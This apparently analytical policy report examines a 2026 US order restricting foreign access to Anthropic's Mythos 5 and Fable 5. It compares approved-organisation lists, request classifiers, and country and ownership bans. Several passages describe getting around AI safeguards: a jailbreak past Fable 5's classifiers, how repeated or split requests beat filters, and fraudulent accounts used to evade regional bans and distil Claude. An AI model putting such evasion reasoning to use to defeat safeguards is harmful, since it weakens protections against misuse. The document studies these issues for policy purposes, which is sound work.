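Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, remarks in passing that shutting down access "may also serve a political purpose", but he offers no evidence that Anthropic had one (*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

The shutdown created pressure. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, most American customers would have had little to complain about. Instead, companies across the United States lost a tool they could lawfully use, and Anthropic told them so in a post that also criticised the order. The government had its own reason to settle because, as Rozenshtein points out, a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

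But if Axios's source is right, officials had asked for a full shutdown that afternoon, so it is odd to describe the shutdown as a way of resisting them. It was also expensive for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier. When Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, Anthropic accepted, although holding out for both models would have kept up more pressure.

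The legal risk is enough to explain the decision on 12 June, but it explains less well why Anthropic didn't restore some Americans' access over the following two weeks, when it could have. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the dispute painful for both sides. A simpler explanation is that it expected a settlement and didn't want to build a passport check it would soon not need.

### The case for a blunt order

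Officials may also have been content with the shutdown. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless defends a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious course. She argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the government should stop the exports first and settle the technical arguments later.

Kessler told the July hearing that a letter to one company doesn't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application does, so Commerce can act within a day. A full shutdown is also easy to verify, because an official only has to try to use the model. To verify a nationality filter, the government would have to examine the provider's records and test whether people could get around it. Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer to someone abroad, as R Street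 Institute points out.

These are good arguments for a pause of a few days while experts look at the evidence, but weaker ones for an order that applied "until further notice", as Lutnick's did. Loveless's argument depends on someone settling the technical merits afterwards, and the published parts of the letter set no date for that. Meanwhile, people who defend computer systems lost a useful tool along with everyone else. R Street quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and called the government's response an "own goal" if its aim was national defence.

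Commerce's order also made it unclear who was responsible for Americans losing access to Fable 5. The export regulations gave Commerce no power to stop Americans in the United States from using the model. Commerce could say it had never restricted them, and Anthropic could say it had no choice. Officials who want a model taken offline for everyone should have to say so and cite a law that allows it, but an order limited to foreigners let them get the same result without doing either.

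## Can access be limited by approved organisation or by type of request instead?

Commerce and Anthropic both had ways to restrict a model without asking about nationality. In a second letter, on 26 June, Commerce reopened Mythos 5 to named organisations. Anthropic had restricted Fable 5 by type of request since its launch. A provider can apply either kind of rule with information it already has, but both still block many harmless users.

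### The list in Annex A

According to Axios, Lutnick's second letter, sent to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in Annex A, including their foreign-national employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the model too. Annex A covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The original order still applied to Fable 5.

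The full list is not public, according to Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for 'trusted partners'*. Anthropic described the organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" in an announcement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Suppose a bank on the list has 40 people on its security team, six of them on work visas. Under the first letter, the bank had to check the status of all 40 and remove the six, and Anthropic had to trust that it had done so. Under the second, Anthropic needed to know only that a request came from the bank, which it could tell from the account or key whichever employee was using it. Since the new rule no longer covered anyone on the team, Anthropic could give all 40 access.

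By 30 June, four days after the letter, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. This shows that a provider can quickly limit access to a list of approved organisations. It is only weak evidence about nationality checks, which Anthropic never tried on its customers.

The letter left some questions about individuals open. It exempted foreign *employees*, so on a strict reading a listed bank would still have needed to check a Polish contractor. It also did not mention a listed firm's customers, who might reach the model through a product the firm had built on it.

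Commerce had never required a licence for Americans in the United States, so an unlisted American firm could lawfully have used Mythos 5 if it limited access to US persons. But Anthropic restored access only to the approved organisations, so a list that exempted foreign employees at certain firms also determined which customers could use the model at all.

### Who was left out and who was let in

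Anthropic had been widening access to its Mythos models before the order. In April only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access through Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). A list of just over 100 organisations would have left out many of them. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

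The foreign partners were in around 15 countries, including India. Financial Express reports that India's electronics and IT secretary, S. Krishnan, asked Washington for assurances that it would not cut off access to advanced AI systems without warning again. He got the impression that the United States meant to keep access stable for partners it trusts. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

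Americans could also lose access. A freelance security researcher in Ohio with a US passport had no employer that Commerce could put in the annex, although the first order had not required a licence for her to use the model at home. Small organisations are likely to have a similar problem, since a government that picks about 100 organisations in two weeks will probably start with those it already knows. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) points out that many of the people who defend water systems and local government computers have little money or staff.

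The published wording did not distinguish between nationalities within a listed firm. Lutnick feared use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence, yet on 27 June a Russian engineer at a listed bank could lawfully use Mythos 5, while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Commerce was relying on the bank to choose its staff carefully, limit access to those who needed it and notice misuse. A large bank may do all this well, but it can't rule out an employee who works for a foreign agency or a thief with an employee's password.

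An approved list also depends on how well the organisations on it are vetted. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners itself, and US officials worried that some were too closely linked to China. According to Semafor, their concern involved a South Korean telecommunications company. The government may have wanted its own list partly because it didn't trust Anthropic's.

But Commerce did not explain its choices either. Legal experts and advocacy groups complained that the selection criteria were unclear, according to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*. A security firm left off the list would not know what it had to fix to get on. In the letter seen by Axios, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed firm could lose, without warning, a tool it depended on.

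### OpenAI's 20 government-approved partners

On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a much shorter list of companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 got access, each with the government's approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them more mildly as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

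Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked for the limited release. The model was to be available through Amazon Bedrock, among other routes, so Amazon would also have had to apply the list, which it could do by cloud account.

OpenAI had received a request rather than a licence requirement. It agreed to it as a short-term step but said this should not become the norm, because the process kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but thought the government should not choose which organisations get access, according to Techzine.

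The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more testing by Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios reported that the administration had given the company permission, but a White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official pointed out that the June executive order bars mandatory licensing of model releases. That may be legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo telling staff that the government was approving access "on a customer by customer basis", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*.

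### Lists that the companies run themselves

OpenAI also vets customers itself. Its programme for security professionals, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. This tier gives them general-purpose models with looser safeguards for work such as analysing malware and checking code. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

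OpenAI tested how much difference this makes with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

The gain from Blue is small because the model's own training still led it to refuse nearly everything in this test, even though OpenAI says Blue removes the outer filters that screen security requests. OpenAI therefore had to train a different version for its most trusted customers. The test is OpenAI's own and consists of especially sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses Blue users in everyday work.

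Applicants for Daybreak may have to describe their organisation, their security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers identity checks and the risks involved. Its published criteria don't mention nationality. OpenAI says it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September, far more than Commerce had listed in Annex A. The number of organisations may be lower, because one organisation can have several workspaces. The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States and extending to partner countries within weeks.

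The tiers have since become more complicated. The table lists the main models under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026. "Fewer refusals" means that the company relaxes the usual safeguards.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Usual safeguards, in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
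| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore helps its users less on the more powerful models. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if her organisation also has Red approval. This matters most to people who work alone, because individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. In August OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals. It now says a few individuals may have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for that exception.

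OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model of the same name on 5 November. A limited number of Red customers got access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

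#### Keeping outsiders off an approved account

A list of approved organisations works only if those organisations don't share the model. If a listed firm built Daybreak into an app, everyone who used the app would reach the model through the firm's account. OpenAI therefore forbids approved organisations from reselling access or letting their customers or any other outsiders use it.

Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber must also send its requests from an approved network address, which makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere. These controls would not stop an employee at the approved office from passing answers to a friend, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and legal promises.

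Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September. The model went first to a select group of defenders through Google's Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams within it and bars them from sharing or reselling access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Team-level access is narrower than the exemption in Annex A, which covered all of a listed organisation's foreign employees.

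Google also planned to open access next to paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers, but gave no date for a general release (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). The company was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026).

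When companies run the lists, they decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and Reddie warns that their commercial interests don't always match the public's. OpenAI says buying its products doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, but an outsider cannot easily check how it decides. But a company can admit thousands of customers over several months and adjust the terms for each model. Commerce's list was much smaller, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement four days after issuing it.

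### How Fable 5 filters requests

Lists of approved organisations are little help for a model that anyone can sign up for. With Fable 5, Anthropic instead limits what people can get from the model.

When Fable 5's safety classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic treats some biology questions the same way.

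Suppose an administrator at a hospital in Lyon asks Fable 5 to plan the nurses' shifts, and it does. She then asks it to look for weaknesses in the hospital's login page, and the classifiers route her request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A security engineer at a Glasswing partner can send the same request to Mythos 5 and get an answer from it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic filters the general public's requests to Fable 5 and limits Mythos 5 to a list of partners.

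A filter has a big practical advantage over a nationality rule because the provider always has the text it needs to check. Anthropic doesn't know that the Brazilian accountant in Chicago exists, but its classifiers can check what her expenses software sends to Fable 5. They can also check requests sent through a shared key or by an agent working overnight. The filter applies equally to American and foreign attackers, which makes sense if the concern is what the model can do.

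#### Where Anthropic drew the line

Anthropic sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request to find flaws in a program is ambiguous, because it could come from a defender or an attacker. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful. Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, and they also block some that are probably benign as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

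The margin gives Anthropic some room for error. If a jailbreak gets a request only slightly past the classifiers, the user gets help with something in the margin, such as routine defensive work, but still can't build an attack. Anthropic classed the bypass that led to the June order as this kind.

### How good was the new classifier?

Anthropic says the classifier it trained during the shutdown blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

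The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, and a new jailbreak might get past the classifier much more often. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier now blocks.

That missing number matters a great deal because nearly all coding requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of every million coding requests use the technique, and that the classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

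| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the technique | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about 1% of the blocked requests would be real uses of the technique, and the rest would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic softens the effect by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of leaving them unanswered. The older model may be good enough for a simple bug, but users with a hard one lose the extra ability they chose Fable 5 for.

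An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that detects one version of a request will probably detect a similar one. Repeated blocked attempts also give the provider a reason to look at the account. OpenAI says flagged activity on its own models can trigger a review of the user's other conversations. Such a review may help it catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

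### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

Even a very accurate filter would struggle with security work, because attackers and defenders ask for the same help. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards may block legitimate users, particularly where defensive and offensive work "can initially look similar". It pauses some suspicious answers while a larger model reviews the conversation. The user's aim is sometimes clear from the context, but attackers can invent context and busy defenders may not give any.

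One of OpenAI's test requests was for a tool that gets past the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A criminal could use it to take over someone's accounts, but a security team might want it to find out what a thief could do with one of its laptops. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request with and without Blue access, and GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to it.

If two people type the same words, the provider can't distinguish them by their requests, just as it can't distinguish two users with identical account records. It can only allow both requests or block both. A better classifier won't help, because the difference lies in who the people are and what they plan to do with the answer. By August, many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

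This is why the companies use filters and lists together. The great majority of requests have nothing to do with hacking, and the filter lets them through without users having to prove who they are. The provider then needs to vet only the people who want help with the remaining, sensitive requests, which is far less work than checking every user's nationality. This approach still excludes legitimate researchers whom no company has approved.

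### Why filtering did not count under the June order

The June order covered both models regardless of how people used them, so Anthropic could not have reduced the number of people who needed a licence by making Fable 5 much safer.

Suppose that 80 million foreign people use a model, that each sends ten requests, and that one request in 100,000 is dangerous. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests would cut their number from 8,000 to 80. That reduction should matter a great deal to a government worried about hacking, but under an order like Lutnick's, all 80 million people need a licence with or without the filter.

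Rerouting requests to Opus 4.8 could have satisfied the order only if Anthropic had rerouted every request from foreign users, including those about recipes and nurses' shifts. Since Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it would have had to reroute everyone's requests, which is much the same as switching Fable 5 off.

Safeguards did matter in the negotiations. Lutnick's letter of 26 June said that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. But these decisions were at Lutnick's discretion. The published parts of the first letter did not say how well a filter had to work, so Anthropic had no set standard to meet.

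The industry had no agreed target either. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives the user, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic would presumably give the Amazon technique a low score for new ability, since Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws.

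Commerce could argue that it was right to ignore the filter until it knew more. Someone had just found a way past it, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An order covering the whole model also meant officials didn't have to judge a classifier under time pressure. This defence is reasonable for the first few days but weaker for the rest of the shutdown, because Commerce had its own testing centre to judge the safeguards.

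## How well do bans by country and by company ownership work?

AI companies were refusing customers in China, Russia and Iran long before the June order, without switching their models off for everyone else. They rely on much the same network addresses and payment details that do little to identify foreign nationals. These signals suit a rule about countries better because they are evidence of where someone is. They still lead companies to block some customers they should allow and allow some they should block, and the companies accept these errors.

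### Supported-country lists

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where people may use its API, and everywhere else is unsupported. China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela are not on the list. OpenAI may suspend an account for using or offering its services in an unsupported place, so the rule also affects an app maker in London with customers in Moscow.

OpenAI draws up the list itself, and its choices do not always match the government's concerns. For example, the list includes Cambodia and Myanmar, although the regulation that Lutnick cited in June names both among the countries whose military intelligence services worry the United States.

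OpenAI used to enforce its list of supported countries loosely. ChatGPT was unavailable in mainland China, but Chinese companies could still build products on the API, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers there that it would start blocking their traffic, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as enforcing an existing policy. The block began on 9 July and also applied to North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Yicai Global reported that the list had 188 entries at the time.

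The cut-off seems to have mattered to ordinary developers, since Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese competitors, quickly posted notices inviting them to switch. But Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said in a statement relayed by OODA Loop that nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China, who could use models running in data centres elsewhere. A Chinese company that lost access to a model through OpenAI in July 2024 could therefore still use it through Microsoft.

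OpenAI also currently blocks customers who use a payment method from outside the supported countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A Russian student in Madrid with only a Russian bank card would be blocked, even though Spain is a supported country.

A traveller who opened an account in a supported country may be unable to use it in an unsupported one, which is how the rule should work. But OpenAI warns that the block can continue after she gets home if she went online with her device while away. She can contact customer support, and if they can't restore her access, they can help her cancel her subscription. OpenAI does not say how often travellers remain blocked after returning home.

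### Who owns the customer?

A country list doesn't catch subsidiaries that companies from banned countries set up in permitted ones. If a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary has a Singaporean address, bank account and internet connection, so it passes every location check without deception.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tried to close this gap by barring organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic reasoned that a government like China's can legally compel a company to share data or help the state's intelligence services, whatever its staff want.

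The rule could affect groups including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times. It also applies to people who never deal with Anthropic directly, because Anthropic requires its business customers and their users to follow its regional policy. In practice, Anthropic has to rely on app makers to notice when one of their customers belongs to a Chinese group.

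OpenAI and Google set different limits. Both confirmed to the Financial Times that they serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups that the Pentagon has listed as linked to China's military, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The sales were legal. OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 10 July, so the sales were continuing ten months after Anthropic changed its terms. Il Sole 24 Ore mentions subsidiaries in Singapore and Hong Kong, but Hong Kong is not on OpenAI's list of supported API locations, so the Hong Kong sales may be Google's.

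#### Working out indirect ownership

To apply an ownership rule, a provider has to know who owns each business customer, how much each owner holds, who owns those owners, and where the companies at the top have their headquarters. When Anthropic verifies an organisation, it collects enough details to begin a search for the owners, but those details don't identify the owners. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it gets the rest of the ownership information.

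Even with complete records, the answer can depend on the arithmetic. Suppose that a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. There are two common ways to work out whether the Dublin firm is Chinese-owned:

- **Check each link.** The Shenzhen company owns most of the Singapore company, which owns most of the Dublin firm. Both links are above 50%, so the Dublin firm is covered.
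- **Multiply the shares.** The Shenzhen company's share of the Dublin firm is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. This is below 50%, so the Dublin firm is not covered.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method. Checking each link in the ownership chain better fits Anthropic's concern about control, because a majority owner can usually outvote the others at every level. The announcement's broader wording about control would probably cover the Dublin firm anyway.

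Now suppose a second Chinese company buys 20% of the Dublin firm directly. Multiplying gives a combined Chinese share of 36% + 20%, or 56%, so the firm is covered under either method. But the provider would notice this only if it had identified both investors and added their shares, and it would have to check again whenever shares changed hands.

### The Commerce Department's 50% rule

Commerce published its own, much more explicit ownership rule the same month. It builds on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters generally need a licence to supply. Before the rule, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company was exempt from the restrictions unless Commerce listed it too. According to the rule's text (Federal Register, 2025), officials feared that listed companies would keep creating new firms to get around the list.

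The new "affiliates rule" extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. In an example from Commerce, Company A and Company B are both listed, and they own 35% and 15% of Company C. Together they own 50%, so C is covered, and A's licensing terms apply to it because they are stricter than B's. C owns 50% of Company D, so D is covered as well. Commerce checks each link in the ownership chain rather than multiplying the shares, which would give A and B only 25% of D.

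The Commerce and Anthropic rules would treat some customers differently. A joint venture split exactly in half meets Commerce's test of "50 percent or more" but not Anthropic's test of more than 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that Commerce's rule also depends on ownership rather than control and excludes American companies, whereas Anthropic's rule has no exception for a subsidiary in Delaware.

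The next table shows how four rules would apply to hypothetical customers, assuming that the affiliates rule is in force and covers hosted models, and that the Chinese parent is on the Entity List. It is doubtful that the rule covers hosted models, because using one may not be an export.

| Customer | Country list | Anthropic's ownership rule | Affiliates rule | June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
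| Singapore subsidiary, wholly Chinese-owned | Allowed | Barred | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Singapore joint venture, 50% Chinese-owned | Allowed | Allowed, unless it is under Chinese control | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Delaware subsidiary, wholly Chinese-owned, with only US persons on its staff in Ohio | Allowed | Barred | Not covered | No licence needed |
| French-owned firm in Lyon with one Chinese engineer | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered | Licence needed for everyone |

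The provider can apply the first three rules using facts about a company, or just its location, without finding out the engineer's nationality. An ownership rule is therefore easier to apply than a nationality rule, but it misses a Chinese intelligence officer who works at the French firm, and it blocks the Delaware company's American staff.

#### When nobody knows who the owners are

Outsiders can't trace the owners of some companies, especially privately held ones. Commerce acknowledged that complying with its rule would take exporters more time than checking names against a list. It pointed them to firms that already research ownership to help companies comply with Treasury sanctions, which use a similar test.

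The affiliates rule requires exporters to find out who owns the other parties to a deal. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't establish how much, it must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption before shipping. If it applies for a licence, it has to describe how it tried to find out and explain why it failed. Liability is strict, so a careful search is no defence. A listed company's minority stake is also a warning sign, though it doesn't trigger the restrictions by itself.

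Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to treat customers whose ownership is unknown, so the company can choose whether to serve them. That choice can matter more than how well it researches ownership. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, has traced the owners of 9,000, and has refused the 150 it found to be Chinese-owned. Another 50 Chinese-owned firms are among the 1,000 it could not trace. Serving all 1,000 would let in 50 firms that the rule covers, while refusing them all would turn away 950 legitimate customers.

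#### The rule is suspended

Commerce's rule has been in force for only six weeks, which is too short to tell whether exporters could have followed it. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended it for a year. Just before that year ran out, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. National Law Review notes that this matches the extension of the trade truce between the United States and China, so whether the rule returns may depend on diplomacy as much as on how well it works.

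### Evidence of leakage

The best evidence that people get around these bans comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect its answers for distillation. Anthropic did not sell to China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so none of the three should have had access.

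| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic gave for the link |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

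Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. It said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running.

In a second accusation in June, Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. The activity ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. If Anthropic is right, this campaign was much larger than the earlier three combined, and it began two months after the company announced stronger checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters used most often.

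The 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer could easily reach that, so an average account might not stand out by volume alone.

Other companies have made similar complaints with less detail. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers. Just Security also reports that three American developers disclosed such copying in February. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about these attempts through an industry body (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)).

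#### How strong is this evidence?

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has not released the data behind them or named the companies that backed up its findings. It also had reasons to publicise the figures, since in the Alibaba letter it asked Congress for tighter controls on chip exports and for penalties on developers who copy models in this way.

None of the first three companies accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims, and Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg. The most direct rebuttal came from Chinese state media. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold China back and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry.

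He is right that it is common, and Anthropic's own post says so. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where normal industry practice begins. But this bears only on whether the copying was wrong. If the laboratories used the accounts at all, they got around the regional ban, whatever they did with the answers.

The DeepSeek figures warrant more caution than the headline total because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't show how much those exchanges improved DeepSeek's models. The claims of large-scale access are much stronger for MiniMax and Alibaba, though they still depend on Anthropic's own account.

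The figures also don't show what share of attempts the ban stopped, because Anthropic doesn't report how many it blocked. If Anthropic has at least 100 million users, the 24,000 accounts are at most 0.024% of them. That share is tiny, but the accounts allegedly served a few well-funded laboratories that the ban was meant to exclude.

### Slack and GitHub: when the wrong people lost access

Older online services offer better-known examples of the opposite mistake, which is blocking people the rule doesn't cover. In December 2018, the workplace messaging service Slack closed a number of accounts because it had linked them to Iran and other places under US sanctions. It had just updated the system that estimated users' locations from their network addresses. Some of the people it cut off lived in countries such as Canada and had only visited Iran.

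Many affected users suspected that Slack had singled out Iranians. Slack replied that it held no information about users' nationality or ethnicity. Its system had treated an old connection from Iran as a sign that the account belonged there. This affected Iranians abroad more than most people because they were more likely to have visited Iran.

Slack apologised within days and restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake. It also decided to block people only while they were connecting from a sanctioned place, and to keep their accounts for when they left. The location data was no more accurate than before, but a user blocked by mistake would now lose a few days of messages rather than her account.

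In July 2019, GitHub, Microsoft's website for storing and sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places. Users there lost their private projects and paid features but could generally still use public projects. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the restrictions depended on where people lived and were located, not on their nationality. GitHub determined this from network addresses, payment history and other information.

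As with Slack, travel could get an account flagged. GitHub let people appeal if they didn't live in a sanctioned place, and Friedman said it could lift a mistaken restriction within hours. An appeal couldn't help a student in Tehran, because GitHub had located her correctly. She had to wait until January 2021, when GitHub announced that the US Treasury had given it a licence to offer its full service in Iran.

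### Why a rule that tolerates mistakes can keep running

Sanctions law, like export law, can penalise a company for an honest mistake, which helps to explain why Slack closed accounts so quickly. But neither Slack nor GitHub shut down worldwide. Only a small share of their users were in sanctioned countries, and a network address can usually be used to identify the country correctly. Each company could block connections that appeared to come from Iran, correct its mistakes and accept that it would fail to block some people.

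Anthropic had even more freedom with its own ownership rule, because it could decide how much evidence it needed before refusing a customer. When it found the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it kept Claude available to everyone else while it worked on better detection, tightened some checks and shared what it knew with other companies.

Under an order like Lutnick's, the maximum civil penalty for the same leak would be about $9 billion if each account counted as one violation, or about $6 trillion if each exchange did. Commerce would be very unlikely to seek that much, but a company's lawyers could not tell it that the leak was an acceptable business cost.

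A country or ownership ban can therefore rely on imperfect signals if whoever sets it accepts that some banned users will get through. Those signals are not enough for a rule that must keep out every covered person, even if the rule concerns only location. To keep out everyone in Shanghai, a provider would have to block every group of accounts that might include someone there. The 24,000 accounts that looked ordinary enough to get past Anthropic's checks suggest that this could be almost any group.

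Commerce's rules sometimes allow for the difficulty of tracing ownership. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers chips rather than AI models, and data-centre operators still have to trace who owns their customers. But because it applies only above a certain scale, one small customer with a hidden Chinese parent need not put the whole data centre in breach.

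## How could an access rule be written so that providers can follow it?

A rule about AI models could allow for small mistakes, as Commerce's chip rule of November 2026 does. For each of six drafting questions, the table compares the June order's approach with one that a provider could follow more easily.

| Question for the rule-writer | June order | Easier to follow | Cost of the easier answer |
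|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule control? | Both models, for any use | Only the dangerous abilities | Leakage whenever a filter fails |
| Whom does it cover? | Every foreign person, and anyone abroad | People and companies tied to listed countries | Hostile users elsewhere get in |
| What evidence is enough? | No published standard | A list of named checks | Some covered users pass the checks |
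| Does it excuse honest errors? | No | Yes, if the provider made the checks | Nobody pays for those leaks |
| How much notice does it give? | None | Hours for the riskiest uses, weeks for the rest | Covered users keep some access meanwhile |
| Who must check? | Anthropic | Whoever knows the user | Leakage when a customer lies or slips up |

Each of the easier answers reduces overblocking.

### Weights, hosted use or a dangerous ability

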